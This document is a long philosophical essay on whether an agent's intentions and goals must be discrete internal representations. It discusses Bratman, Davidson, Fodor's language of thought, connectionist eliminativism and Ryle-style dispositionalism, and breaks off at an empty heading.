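# Do Intentions and Goals Have to Be Discrete Representations Inside an Agent?

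## What does it mean to say that an agent has an intention or a goal?

An intention is the state of being settled on doing something, in a way that guides planning and action. People constantly attribute intentions to one another, and they attribute goals even more freely, including to animals and machines. Statements such as "she intends to leave" and "the program wants to win" attribute a mental state to an agent. Philosophers disagree about what makes such statements true. Some hold that they are true when something inside the agent represents the aim and helps to cause the behaviour. Others hold that they are true because of how the agent as a whole tends to act, think and feel, whatever is going on inside.

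Suppose a woman intends to catch the 8:10 train tomorrow. She sets an alarm for 6:30 and turns down a friend's invitation to breakfast at eight. In the morning her bus doesn't come, so she takes a taxi to the station. Someone who watched all this without knowing about the train would see three unconnected acts. Saying that she intends to catch the 8:10 connects them, and it also supports the prediction that if no taxi had come, she would have looked for another way to get there.

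### Desire, intention and goal

She wants to catch the train, but she would have liked the breakfast too, and there is nothing irrational in that. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) describes someone who wants to play basketball today and also wants to finish a paper today, knowing that he cannot do both. He can reasonably have both desires, but he would be open to criticism if he intended to do both, because intentions have to fit together into a plan that he could, as far as he knows, carry out.

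Intending seems to include wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reports a consensus on this, provided that "want" covers whatever moves a person to act. The woman may dread the meeting at the other end of the line and travel only out of duty, but she still wants to catch the train in the thin sense that she is trying to. But even a person's strongest desire is not always an intention. The evening before, the woman might have wanted to go more than she wanted to stay without having decided to go. Or suppose that the 8:10 and the 8:25 suit her equally well, and she picks the 8:10. She likes each train as much as she did before, but she has now settled which one to take.

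A goal is the outcome at which an agent's behaviour aims. This definition doesn't specify how the aiming works, so it applies to a cat at a mousehole or a chess program as well as to a commuter. Even a person may have a goal without intending to achieve it. Bratman imagines an ambidextrous player who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to steer a missile into a target in each. Both games are hard, and hitting either target earns a reward, but the player knows that the games are linked so that he can't hit both. Playing both at once is a good strategy. Yet if he intends to hit one target then, by symmetry, he intends to hit the other, and he has two intentions that he knows cannot both succeed. Bratman concludes that he doesn't intend to hit either target. Hitting each target is still one of his goals in the broad sense, since it guides what one of his hands is doing.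 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that other philosophers would rather say that the player intends both hits and that the demand that intentions be consistent has exceptions.

The woman still intends to catch the 8:10 while she is asleep. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* distinguishes standing attitudes, which a person has even when they play no part in what she is doing or thinking, from occurrent ones, which are at work at that moment. The thought "8:10!" that crosses her mind as she brushes her teeth lasts only a second or two, so it is not the intention itself. Someone who believes intentions are inner items can say that hers is stored while she sleeps, as a phone stores tomorrow's alarm while its screen is dark. A sceptic can reply that having the intention while asleep is just being someone who will get up and go when the alarm rings.

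A minority of philosophers deny that intending is a mental state. Michael Thompson, building on Elizabeth Anscombe's work, argues that to intend an action is to be already in the course of doing it, however little has happened so far. Ordinary English gives this some support, since people naturally say "she's catching the 8:10 train tomorrow" the night before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the case of a man who intends to walk home by the shortest route but has already taken a wrong turn. If he is no longer in the course of walking home by the shortest route, the theory is false, because he still intends to do so. If he is, then his steps are directed at something that has become impossible, and it is hard to see what could direct them at it except a state of intending it. Most philosophers of action accept that there is such a state and argue about its nature.

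### What an intention does

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman asks why people form intentions in advance instead of deciding what to do as each situation arises. He answers that deliberation takes time, so people cannot leave every decision until the moment of action, and that they need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Intentions help because of the roles they play in further thinking.

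An intention settles what to do. Once the woman has decided on the 8:10, she does not reconsider each time she learns something new, such as that the fare has gone up. She can reconsider, and should if she hears that the line has closed, but by default she keeps to her decision. Bratman accepts the seemingly odd consequence that it can be reasonable for her to act on an intention she would reasonably have dropped had she stopped to reconsider, because reconsidering takes time and can disrupt other plans that depend on that intention.

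An intention also rules out incompatible options. Because the woman intends to take the train, she doesn't even consider breakfast at eight, so she never weighs its pleasure against the benefit of being on time. She would still consider breakfast on Saturday.

An intention also prompts reasoning about means. She has to work out how to get to the station only because she intends to catch a train. She had planned to take the bus, and when that fails she has to find another way. She may compare a taxi with a neighbour's car on cost and speed, but her intention limits her to options that would get her to the train. The intention also normally controls what she does when the time comes, so she gets on the train.

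Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this account into a design for an artificial agent. The agent stores its intentions, grouped into plans that may have gaps, and one component proposes ways to fill the gaps. A filter discards options that clash with existing plans, but an override mechanism keeps those that seem worth reconsidering. Unlike the list of roles above, theirs includes an effect on belief. An agent who plans to attend a meeting can reason about the rest of her day on the assumption that she will be there. In such a machine, an intention is a stored entry that a programmer could find and delete.

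It does not follow that people work in the same way, because more than one arrangement might fill the roles Bratman describes. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani makes a similar point about a related dispute, whether intentions are just combinations of beliefs and desires. He argues that the answer hardly matters to someone building an agent, so long as intentions play a role in the system that mere desires do not.

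### Content, representation, disposition and realiser

Intending, like believing and hoping, is what philosophers call a propositional attitude: a mental state with a content. The content is what the state is about, and in the woman's case the words "to catch the 8:10" specify it. Her friend might hope that she catches the 8:10, or fear it, so the same content can go with different attitudes. (Some philosophers think that the content of an intention is an action rather than a proposition, but the label has stuck.)

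An internal representation is a state inside a system that stands for something and that the system uses for that reason. The woman's phone, for example, stores a number that stands for 6:30, and it rings when its clock matches that number. A worn stair also carries information about how much people have walked on it, but the staircase doesn't use that information, so the wear is not a representation in this sense. The alarm setting is also discrete, because she can delete it without changing her other alarms.

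A disposition is a readiness to behave, think or feel in certain ways under certain conditions. Glass, for example, is fragile before anyone strikes it. On the night before her journey, the woman is disposed to get up when the alarm rings, to look for a taxi if the bus fails, and to feel annoyed if the train leaves without her. Most philosophers think that a disposition needs an underlying basis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a new rubber band, which stretches and springs back because of what it is made of. The structure in virtue of which a thing has a disposition, or a person has a mental state, is called the realiser of that disposition or state.

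The same disposition can have different realisers in different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) makes the corresponding point about pain. Functionalism holds that a state belongs to a mental kind because of the role it plays. Pain, very roughly, is whatever state tends to result from injury and to cause wincing and a wish to be rid of it. Some kind of neural activity might fill that role in humans, while something quite different could fill it in a silicon-based Martian, who would still be in pain.

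### Three questions in one

Asking whether intentions and goals have to be discrete representations inside an agent means asking three different questions, and people can easily argue for an answer to one and believe they have answered the others.

Almost everyone would agree that something in the woman's brain helps to explain why she hailed the taxi, but philosophers dispute whether attributing an intention or goal to her is a claim about that something. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, observes that people describe AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, as wanting to win, although on his account nothing in its structure corresponds to a desire or an intention. Lee could predict its moves only by asking what a rational opponent would do. Bridewell's claim about the structure is rather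 hasty, since AlphaGo did compute estimates of which side would win, and one could count those as representing its goal. Its inner workings explain its moves whether or not any of them counts as a desire.

An inner explanation of behaviour doesn't have to include a representation of a goal. The make-up of a rubber band explains why it returns to its old shape, but nothing in the band represents that shape. In *What is an intention?*, however, Yaffe (2022) says the dominant view among philosophers is that intentions are mental representations of future states, subject to distinctive norms of rationality.

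Someone can explain an agent's goals by its internal states and still deny that each goal is a separate item inside it. Early functionalists, especially Hilary Putnam, compared the mind to a machine that runs on a table of instructions. Each instruction specifies that if the machine is in state *S* and receives input *I*, it goes into state *S′* and produces output *O*. The machine is in exactly one state at a time, and that state belongs to the machine as a whole. If a very simple agent can have at most two goals, catching a train and posting a letter, four states cover every combination: neither goal, only the first, only the second, or both.

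| State of the whole agent | If the bus fails | If it passes a postbox |
|---|---|---|
| A (train and letter) | takes a taxi | posts the letter |
| B (train only) | takes a taxi | walks on |
| C (letter only) | goes home | posts the letter |
| D (neither) | goes home | walks on |

An agent that gives up the train and keeps the letter moves from state A to state C. Its current state and the table together explain everything it does, so its behaviour has an inner explanation. Whether state A has a train part and a letter part depends on how someone built the agent. A builder could use two switches, one for each goal, so that flipping one would remove its goal and leave the other alone. A builder could also use a single dial with four positions, and then no part of the mechanism would belong to the train rather than to the letter. The two versions behave alike in every situation the table covers.

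The dial shows only that such an agent is possible, and it is a poor model of a person. To cover every combination of twenty independent goals, it would need more than a million positions, while twenty switches would be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most functionalists no longer treat mental states as states of the whole machine. They define them together, as a family of states that interact with one another and with the world, which leaves more room for separate items. Still, although economy of design is a reason to expect separate parts in a complicated agent, it is no reason to think that having a goal consists in having such a part.

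An agent might also represent its goals without representing each one separately. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions philosophers who think that mental representations may be more like maps than sentences. A street map shows the distance from the station to every café in town without a separate mark for each distance.

Three families of views give different accounts of what makes it true that the woman intends to catch the 8:10. Representationalism, which Jerry Fodor did the most to develop, holds that she has an internal representation of catching the train and that it plays the causal role of an intention. Dispositionalism, which descends from Gilbert Ryle, holds that she has a suitable pattern of dispositions, whatever underlies them. Interpretationism, most often associated with Daniel Dennett, holds that she has whatever intentions the best interpretation of her behaviour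 as rational assigns to her.

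## Why think an intention must be a distinct representation inside the agent?

Three arguments have done much to make representationalism seem necessary. Donald Davidson argued that the reason for which someone acts must be a cause of her action. Jerry Fodor argued that people could not think the range of thoughts they do unless their brains contained symbols. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that ordinary talk about beliefs and desires assumes separate inner states, so if the brain has no such states, there are no beliefs or desires.

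### Acting on one reason and not another

Suppose it is raining when the bus doesn't come. The woman intends to catch her train, and she also wants to keep her new coat dry. Either would be reason enough to hail a taxi, but she may have hailed it only to catch the train.

Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, reprints the 1963 paper in which he argued from the difference between having a reason and acting on it. He takes a reason to be a pair of states: a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind. The woman wants to do something that will get her to the station in time, and she believes that hailing a taxi will. The attitude doesn't have to be a desire in the everyday sense, since a sense of duty or a passing whim would do. In premises, the argument is roughly this:

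1. A person can have two reasons for an action and act on only one of them.
2. Both reasons make the action sensible from her point of view, so making it sensible cannot be what singles out the reason she acted on.
3. What singles it out is that it caused the action and the other reason did not.
4. So the reason on which someone acts is a cause of her action.

It is hard to deny that people sometimes act on only one of their reasons. Davidson imagines a man who thinks he is poisoning Charles to spare Charles pain, but who also wants Charles out of the way. The man may be wrong about which motive made him do it, and he could hardly be wrong unless there were a fact about which one did.

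Opponents have mostly attacked the claim that only a cause could make the difference. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers at the time Davidson wrote were convinced that reasons could not cause anything. A. I. Melden, for example, held that a reason explains an action by redescribing it. A driver approaching a turn raises his arm, and we understand the movement once we see it as signalling. Davidson agreed that reasons redescribe actions, but he didn't think this settled whether reasons are causes. The driver might know that the turn is coming and that he ought to signal, but raise his arm for some other reason, perhaps to wave to a friend. He would then have a reason to signal and make the right movement, but it would be false that he raised his arm because he ought to signal. Davidson also argued that redescription doesn't rule out causation. Saying that an injured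 man was burned redescribes his injury by mentioning its cause.

*Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* offers a different reply. Someone who thinks reasons are causes must explain why a person acts on one reason rather than another by saying that it was motivationally stronger. Someone who denies that reasons are causes can say the same, so neither side would have an advantage. But if "stronger" just means "the one that moved her", the explanation is empty. If it means the reason she cared about more, the explanation is sometimes wrong, because people do not always act on what they care about most. Davidson makes a similar distinction in discussing weakness of will, where the reason with the most causal force may not be the one the agent judges best. He makes a fairly modest claim for the causal view, which is that it gives an account of the "because" in "she did it because she wanted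 to catch the train", and that he knows of no satisfactory alternative.

### Causes without inner sentences

Even if Davidson is right that reasons are causes, it doesn't follow that someone who intends to catch the 8:10 has an inner representation of catching it. Davidson counts states and dispositions as causes in the ordinary sense in which a plate breaks because it had a crack, with some event that triggers the effect. In the driver's case, that event is his noticing that the turn has come. None of this requires a stored sentence, and Davidson didn't posit any.

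Davidson also denied that the causes have to correspond to anything a scientist would recognise as a reason. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Presumably some physical laws cover the case, but nobody would look for a law connecting events on page 5 with events on page 13. Davidson thought that the laws covering reasons and actions might likewise be neurological, chemical or physical, and might not sort events into reasons and actions. If so, "her intention to catch the 8:10" could refer to a cause of her hailing the taxi even if a neuroscientist's inventory of her brain did not include that intention.

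In 1963 Davidson went further and said that the phrase "the intention with which James went to church" just gives a fuller description of James's going to church, namely that he went to please his mother. It doesn't name an event, attitude, disposition, object or anything else. Davidson later gave up part of this view, because someone may intend to build a squirrel house and never start, which leaves no action for the phrase to describe. He came to think that intending to do something in the future was the basic notion, and the one he found hardest to explain.

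To get from his conclusion to distinct inner states, one has to add that if the woman acted because of the train and not the coat, her two reasons must be two separate items in her. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit described a kind of explanation that makes this seemingly trivial step doubtful. Suppose that a sealed flask of water cracks when the water boils. Particular molecules broke the glass, but if they had been elsewhere, others would have broken it. The water's temperature ensures that some molecules will hit the glass hard enough, though it isn't itself a further thing that hits the glass. It is therefore true and informative to say that the flask cracked because the water was boiling. Jackson and Pettit call this a program explanation, because a computer's program similarly ensures a result without being one of the electrical events that produce it. An intention could explain an action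 in the same way. Given that the woman intends to catch the train, some process in her brain will get her to the station, but it need not be the same process every time, or always have a separable part corresponding to the intention.

One difficulty for this proposal is that a property can ensure an effect without explaining it. If a priest has blessed the water, then its being boiling and blessed also ensures that the flask will crack, but the blessing is irrelevant. So the proposal needs a further test of relevance, such as whether the flask would have cracked without the blessing. Jaegwon Kim raised the more general worry that the underlying physical events seem to do all the causing, leaving none for the higher-level property. But this worry applies to temperature as much as to intention, and a representationalist should hesitate to use it because inner symbols are also higher-level items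 that brain cells realise.

The rain is a harder problem for the proposal. If she hails the taxi because of a reason only when she would not have hailed it without that reason, the woman may have acted on neither of her reasons, since without the train she would have taken the taxi to protect her coat, and without the coat she would have taken it to catch the train. A defender of the proposal has to look at more than whether she hails a taxi. The woman asks for the station rather than a dry café, tells the driver to hurry, and would get out and run if he stopped in traffic with five minutes to go. All of these depend on the train and not on the coat. I see no reason why such dependences should require two separable items, since they could hold because of how she is organised as a whole.

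A representationalist can insist that even if these details matched, the agent might still have acted for only one reason. Separate inner items would explain how that could happen. It is less clear that anyone's ordinary use of "because" commits them to thinking it possible.

### The climber who lets go

A reason can also cause an action without the person's acting on that reason. In Davidson's example, taken from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. His attempt to kill the victim caused the death, but it seems wrong to say that he killed him intentionally. David Armstrong suggested that events have to unfold roughly as the agent reasoned they would. This condition may handle the case because the pigs intervene after the man has acted, though Davidson isn't sure.

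In Davidson's own example, from a 1973 essay, the accident happens inside the agent. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens. They have caused exactly the movement they would have justified, but he never chose to let go and did not do so intentionally.

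We can't show that intentions must be distinct states by saying that the climber lacked one, the intention to let go, because adding it wouldn't remove the problem. Davidson considers adding a want to loosen his hold, and points out that we would still have to ask how this want caused the loosening. The same problem arises with an intention, since the climber might decide to let go in a minute's time and be so appalled by his decision that his hand opens now. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause actions.

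What the frightened climber lacks seems to be control. A man who was letting go on purpose would shake his hand free if the rope caught on his glove, and would tighten his grip if the other man shouted that he had nearly reached a ledge and the climber changed his mind. The frightened man's hand would do neither. An inner representation of the aim, against which the brain checks the movement as it goes along, would explain the difference, and this is probably the best support that the climber offers to representationalism. Still, the difference is one in what each man would do if circumstances changed, so a dispositionalist can appeal to it as well. (John McDowell, whose views *McDowell on action and intention #1* (2017) describes, rejects the picture of intentions as inner items that set the body moving.)

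### Fodor's language of thought

On Fodor's account of the inner causes, having a propositional attitude is "being in some computational relation to an internal representation". *A Defense of Intentional Realism* (Klempner 1997) quotes this definition and sets out Fodor's theory in order to reject it. The representation is a sentence in an inner code called Mentalese. To believe that it is raining is to have a Mentalese sentence with that meaning, which the brain processes in the way that makes it a belief.

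Philosophers often describe these ways of processing as boxes. The same sentence, meaning *I catch the 8:10*, could be in the woman's belief box, her desire box or her intention box. A sentence is in the intention box if it plays the roles that Bratman gives to intentions, wherever it is in the brain. The artificial agent that Bratman, Israel and Pollack designed is fairly similar, in that it stores its plans.

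Inner sentences are attractive because they would explain how the content of a thought can affect what a body does. A machine can follow a rule to write down *Q* when given sentences of the form *P or Q* and *not P*. It responds only to the shapes of the symbols, but the rule will never take it from true sentences to a false one. If the woman's brain contains sentences meaning *I take the bus or I take a taxi* and *I don't take the bus*, then a purely physical process can lead it to *I take a taxi*. Klempner thinks that securing the causal power of attitudes was one of Fodor's main motives. Fodor once wrote that it would be the end of the world if his wanting was not literally responsible for his reaching.

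In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor set three conditions for a scientific psychology to count as endorsing beliefs and desires. It has to posit states that can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied; these states have to have causal powers; and the generalisations of everyday psychology have to be largely true of them. An example of such a generalisation is that people who want something and believe that an action will get it tend, other things being equal, to do the action. These conditions mention neither sentences nor separate storage. Someone could accept all of them and think that the states in question belonged to the whole agent. Fodor therefore needs another argument for the inner code, and he gets it from the way that thoughts come in families:

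1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement.
3. Representations whose parts can be rearranged in this way make up a language of thought.
4. So people think in a language of thought.

Fodor calls the fact in the first premise systematicity. It doesn't depend on the claim that people can think infinitely many thoughts, which a sceptic can reject because people are finite. Klempner explains systematicity with Fodor's comparison to a phrase book. A tourist who has memorised whole phrases may be able to say something without knowing how to say its converse, but a native speaker who can say one can say the other. Intentions seem to be systematic too, since a woman who can intend to drive Ann to Ben's house can also intend to drive Ben to Ann's.

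Klempner accepts that thoughts are systematic but denies that this requires inner sentences. She thinks attitudes are complex dispositions to behave, which she takes to be entirely consistent with systematicity. One could develop her claim by looking at when we attribute thoughts. If someone could not tell John's loving Mary from Mary's loving John, we would hesitate to credit that person with either belief. Being able to have both thoughts might therefore be part of what we mean by being able to have one. Fodor would surely reply, correctly, that this does not explain how a brain makes both thoughts possible. Some mechanism must give people these abilities, and one with reusable parts is a very good candidate.

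But reusable parts do not have to form sentences. On a map with movable pins, anyone who can put the café north of the station can put the station north of the café, although the map has no subject or verb. And even if thoughts are sentences, a person need not have a separate sentence for each attitude. The woman, if asked, would say that she intends to be out of the house by eight. She may never have stored this separately, because it follows so easily from her plan to catch the 8:10. A defender of the language of thought can say that her brain produces the sentence when she needs it, but in that case, beforehand she had only a disposition to produce it.

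The most prominent recent defence of Fodor's hypothesis is *The Best Game in Town*, by Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum. In addition to systematicity, they appeal to a group of six properties of a language-like format, including separate constituents, logical operators and a structure of predicates and arguments. They argue that these properties tend to occur together, citing evidence from vision, infants, animals and social psychology. Critics can question whether the properties belong together, since another format might have some of them. The evidence also concerns the format of representations that the mind uses in various tasks. If intentions are representations, this evidence would make it more likely that they are language-like, but it does not show that intending consists in having a representation.

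Klempner retells a joke about cereal that Fodor made in discussing Gilbert Ryle. Asked why Wheaties are the breakfast of champions, a dietician says that they contain vitamins, and a philosopher of Ryle's sort says that a fair number of champions eat them. Fodor's theory resembles the dietician's answer. It is a hypothesis about what gives people their beliefs and intentions. It could be true of every human being without being true of every possible agent, and without being what "she intends to catch the train" means.

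### What if the brain has no separate beliefs?

In *Belief and cognitive architecture*, Ramsey observes that Fodor defended the reality of propositional attitudes by arguing that the mind is plausibly a symbol processor, while Ramsey and Stich argued against their reality using a rival account of the mind. Both arguments depend on the assumption that attitudes require inner states of a particular sort.

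Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, call this assumption propositional modularity. It is the view that beliefs and desires are states that have contents, help to cause behaviour and other attitudes, and are functionally discrete, which means roughly that each can come, go or have effects without the others. The three philosophers think everyday psychology relies on this assumption throughout. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice wants to send some email and to talk to her research assistant, and she can do both at her office. She may go there only because she wants to talk to the assistant, although on another day wanting to send the email would have been enough to take her there. Inspector Clouseau has two sets of beliefs, one about a closed hotel and one about a cancelled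 train, each of which would show that the butler is lying. He may draw that conclusion from either set or from both. Alice's case is like Davidson's, but Ramsey, Stich and Garon also conclude from it that her two desires are distinct states, only one of which caused her to go.

Their argument can be put like this:

1. Everyday psychology is a theory that posits functionally discrete beliefs and desires.
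2. In some neural networks, information is spread so widely that no functionally discrete state carries any one belief.
3. If human memory works like these networks, nothing in people is close enough to what everyday psychology posits.
4. So if human memory works like these networks, there are no beliefs or desires.

The conclusion is conditional, and Ramsey and colleagues do not argue that the brain works this way. They note that someone who finds it absurd to deny that beliefs exist can reverse the argument and conclude that the brain does not work this way.

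To show the kind of network they meant, they built a very small one. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units between input and output, and one output unit. Each unit passed activity to the next layer through connections of different strengths, or weights. For the inputs, the researchers coded sixteen sentences as strings of sixteen ones and zeros. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have legs". They trained the network with backpropagation, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors, until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", two sentences that were not in its training set.

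The network had 68 connections, and no single one stored the fact that dogs have fur. Every answer drew on many weights, and each weight contributed to many answers. The researchers then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's throughout, and no particular difference corresponded to the added fact, whereas a memory model with one entry per fact would have had one extra entry. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it made no sense to ask whether the representation of a given fact had played a part in a given answer.

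One objection to Ramsey and colleagues is that a network with sixteen sentences is not a model of human memory. They reply that it only has to illustrate what would follow if human memory were similar. Others suggested that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network receives that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues reply that people have had most of their beliefs for years. You have probably believed for a long time that kangaroos are marsupials, but a network has only one pattern of activity at a time. A further suggestion is that the belief is a lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that these dispositions are inseparable in the network, so we could not say that one was active while another was idle, as Clouseau's case requires.

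### Separate in function, shared in material

Andy Clark and others replied that states can be separate in function while sharing the same units and weights. The earlier example of the simple agent with the train and the letter can illustrate this if the agent has one unit with two inputs. The unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. An input of (0.6, 0.8) means that the bus has failed, and (0.8, −0.6) means that there is a postbox ahead. If the output is 1, the agent acts on this information, and if the output is 0, it carries on.

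| Goals | Weights | Output when the bus fails | Output at a postbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train only | 0.6 and 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Letter only | 0.8 and −0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1.4 and 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights for both goals together are the sums of the weights for each, so neither weight belongs only to the train goal or only to the letter goal. Yet someone can remove the letter goal by subtracting 0.8 from one weight and −0.6 from the other, and the agent will respond to a missing bus exactly as before. We can also calculate whether the letter goal played a part when the bus failed. Its contribution was 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0, so it played none.

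This example shows that representations can share every weight and still be discrete in the sense that matters to Ramsey and colleagues, but it does not show that their network was like this. The example works because the two inputs do not interfere with each other. In their network, the codes for "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" had eight ones each and shared six of them, and the hidden units did more than add. Ramsey and colleagues admit that a hidden system of discrete coding would seriously undermine their argument, but they think critics must show that one is likely. Researchers can look for such coding experimentally in today's much larger networks. Clark called his version of the reply "dog-legged realism". Stich later responded that he found it clever but still disagreed, and he described their differences as rather fussy and technical compared with the larger question of what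 was at stake in denying that there are beliefs.

Other critics deny that everyday psychology makes any claim about how the brain stores information. Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that the argument presupposes that everyday psychology is a theory, and so a candidate for replacement. Even if it is a theory, the examples are evidence for different amounts of inner structure. Henry's forgetting is evidence for very little, because losing one attitude at a time requires only that the agent have a state that lacks that attitude and keeps the rest. The agent that ran on a single dial, for instance, could give up one goal and keep the other.

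Alice's case is harder, because both of her desires lead to the same office and only one is supposed to have taken her there. Suppose neuroscientists found that nothing in her brain, and nothing about what she would have done in other circumstances, settled which one it was. Ramsey and colleagues would compare her desires to caloric, the fluid that chemists once thought was heat, which turned out not to exist. But theories can also be wrong about things that do exist, as Ptolemy was about the planets, and Ramsey and colleagues concede that which comparison fits is a judgement call. William Lycan, whom they quote, was willing to give up large parts of the everyday theory of belief and still say that there are beliefs. In Alice's case, it would be a much smaller change to say that she had both desires and that there was no fact about which of them took her to the office.

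## Is it a mistake to treat intentions and desires as inner objects?

Ramsey, Stich and Garon assumed that people who speak of Alice's two desires are speaking of two things inside Alice, and then asked whether her brain contains any such things. Several philosophers reject that assumption as reification, which means treating a property, condition or activity of something as if it were itself a thing. They say that Alice's wanting to do two things doesn't mean there are two wants inside her.

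### From a verb to an object

For the woman who means to catch the 8:10, the inference that these critics have in mind goes in small steps:

1. She intends to catch the 8:10.
2. So she has an intention to catch the 8:10.
3. So there is an intention that she has.
4. So there is an item inside her that is this intention.
5. So this item has a location and causal powers, and it made her hail the taxi.

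The step from 1 to 2 only replaces a verb with a noun, as when we say that a man who limps has a limp. The step to 3 is also harmless, provided that "there is" means no more than it does in "there is a good chance of rain". The problem is step 4, because nothing before it mentions anything inside the woman, and the word "has" doesn't imply it, since she also has a birthday. A surgeon who opened the limping man's leg might find a torn tendon that explains the limp, but not the limp itself. Step 5 is hard to resist after accepting step 4, because things inside bodies have locations and push other things around.

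This objection to the inference is correct, but it doesn't show that claim 4 is false. Anyone who believes claim 4 just needs a better argument than the fact that people have intentions, and Fodor offered one. Some critics go further and argue that claim 4 could not be true, because an intention is not the kind of thing that could be an item anywhere.

In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, an essay on Gilbert Ryle's 1949 book, Dennett illustrates the mistake with a man whose bank tells him that he is overdrawn. The man concludes that the bank is holding a peculiar substance, anti-cash, in a container with his name on it. When a deposit of £300.46 clears his overdraft of £200.43, he supposes that cash and anti-cash annihilate each other and leave £100.03. He wonders how the bank insulates the containers and whether it could keep both substances in one box.

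The man's sums are right, but he is wrong about what kind of fact the figures represent. According to Dennett, a bank statement describes a large system of interlocking dispositions, such as the bank's disposition to honour the customer's payments up to a certain amount and to charge him at a certain rate. The bank has to keep track of all this somehow, but how it does so is a question for its technicians. A financial genius could know everything worth knowing about bank balances without knowing how the bank keeps track of them.

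The comparison works even if the bank keeps a discrete record. Suppose one bank stores a running total for each customer, while another stores only a list of payments and adds them up when someone asks for the balance. If a customer at each bank is overdrawn by £200.43, a technician can find an entry that reads −200.43 at the first bank, but not at the second until someone asks. "Overdrawn by £200.43" still means the same thing at both banks. Similarly, two people might both intend to catch the 8:10 even though only one of them has a stored entry for it.

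An intention, though, depends more closely on a person's present inner condition than a debt depends on the bank's records. If a computer failure wipes out a customer's record, he still owes the money, because the debt rests on past payments and on the law. But if the woman lost whatever in her brain keeps her set on the 8:10, she would no longer intend to catch it.

Dennett warns against taking the comparison too literally. A bank can, and legally must, spell out exactly what it is disposed to do for a customer, whereas Ryle knew better than to define vanity or wit as a list of responses to stimuli. Dennett also thinks Ryle was too sure that discoveries about the brain would do little to answer his questions. He says Ryle might have been right if brains were not so much more complicated than banks. Dennett suggests that the really tough problems in cognitive science may concern how brain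 mechanisms relate to what people do, which Ryle did not discuss.

### Can anyone count believings?

At least one philosopher seems to hold the view that the critics attack. Hunter, in *The Nature of Believing*, admits that few philosophers would endorse the picture of beliefs as inner entities when he puts it bluntly, but he finds it in a recent textbook by José Luis Bermúdez. Bermúdez says that representations are in one sense "simply objects like any other" and gives beliefs and desires as examples of the representations that interest him.

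Hunter traces the picture partly to an ambiguity. "Belief" can mean what a person believes, or it can mean her believing it. If Jones believes that the 504 streetcar stops at Garden Avenue and also that it stops at Fern, we can say she has two beliefs, but we are counting the propositions that would be true if she were right, not states in her. Hunter compares this with owning, where English has no such ambiguity. If Ingrid owns twenty books, she has twenty possessions. Hunter thinks nothing in our understanding of ownership could tell us whether she also has twenty possessings or just one possessing of twenty books, and that we are not ignorant of some fact that would. "Intention" is ambiguous in the same way. A woman with three intentions for Saturday intends to do three things, and we can count them without knowing anything about her brain.

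He thinks a deeper source of the picture is a confusion between two kinds of property. Being a chair is what philosophers call a sortal property. It makes something the sort of thing it is, so we can count chairs and ask whether this chair is the one that was here yesterday. Being tall is a quality. We can count the tall chairs in a room but not the "talls". If a chair is tall in the morning, short at lunchtime and tall again in the afternoon, it makes little sense to ask whether its afternoon tallness is the same one it had in the morning.

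Hunter argues that believing is like being tall. Jones may have two reasons for believing that the streetcar stops at Garden Avenue, but she cannot have two believings of it the way she has two lungs. Hunter borrows an example from Anthony Kenny, who said it was a mistake to ask how many senses of humour Oliver Cromwell had. It would also be a mistake to answer "one", as though Cromwell might have had five. Hunter does not say this about everything mental, since he allows that we can count aches and pains, and that imagining and inferring also seem to be particular occurrences.

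Helen Steward argued along similar lines in *The Ontology of Mind* (1997), and Hunter cites her and Kenny as fellow opponents of "token" beliefs. Philosophers distinguish tokens from types. The word "letter", for example, contains six letter tokens but only four letter types. Many philosophers hold that each token mental state, such as this woman's intention this evening, is identical with a token state of her brain. Steward objected that they were modelling states on events. The woman's deciding at nine o'clock to take the 8:10 is a datable event that happened once, but her intending all night to take it is not a long event. If states are not particulars at all, it makes no sense to ask which particular in her brain her intention is.

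A representationalist can reply that there may be something to count. Perhaps a brain can keep two records of one plan, as a phone can have two alarms set for 6:30. The critics would say that these are two records, not two intendings, just as a traveller who sets two alarms does not plan to get up twice. That seems right, but it doesn't show that there are no such records. A chair's tallness is not one of its parts, yet the chair may be tall because it has long legs, and we can count the legs. Similarly, Hunter's test is good evidence that intending is not a part of the woman, but she might still intend to catch the train because of some part of her.

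### Who or what does the intending?

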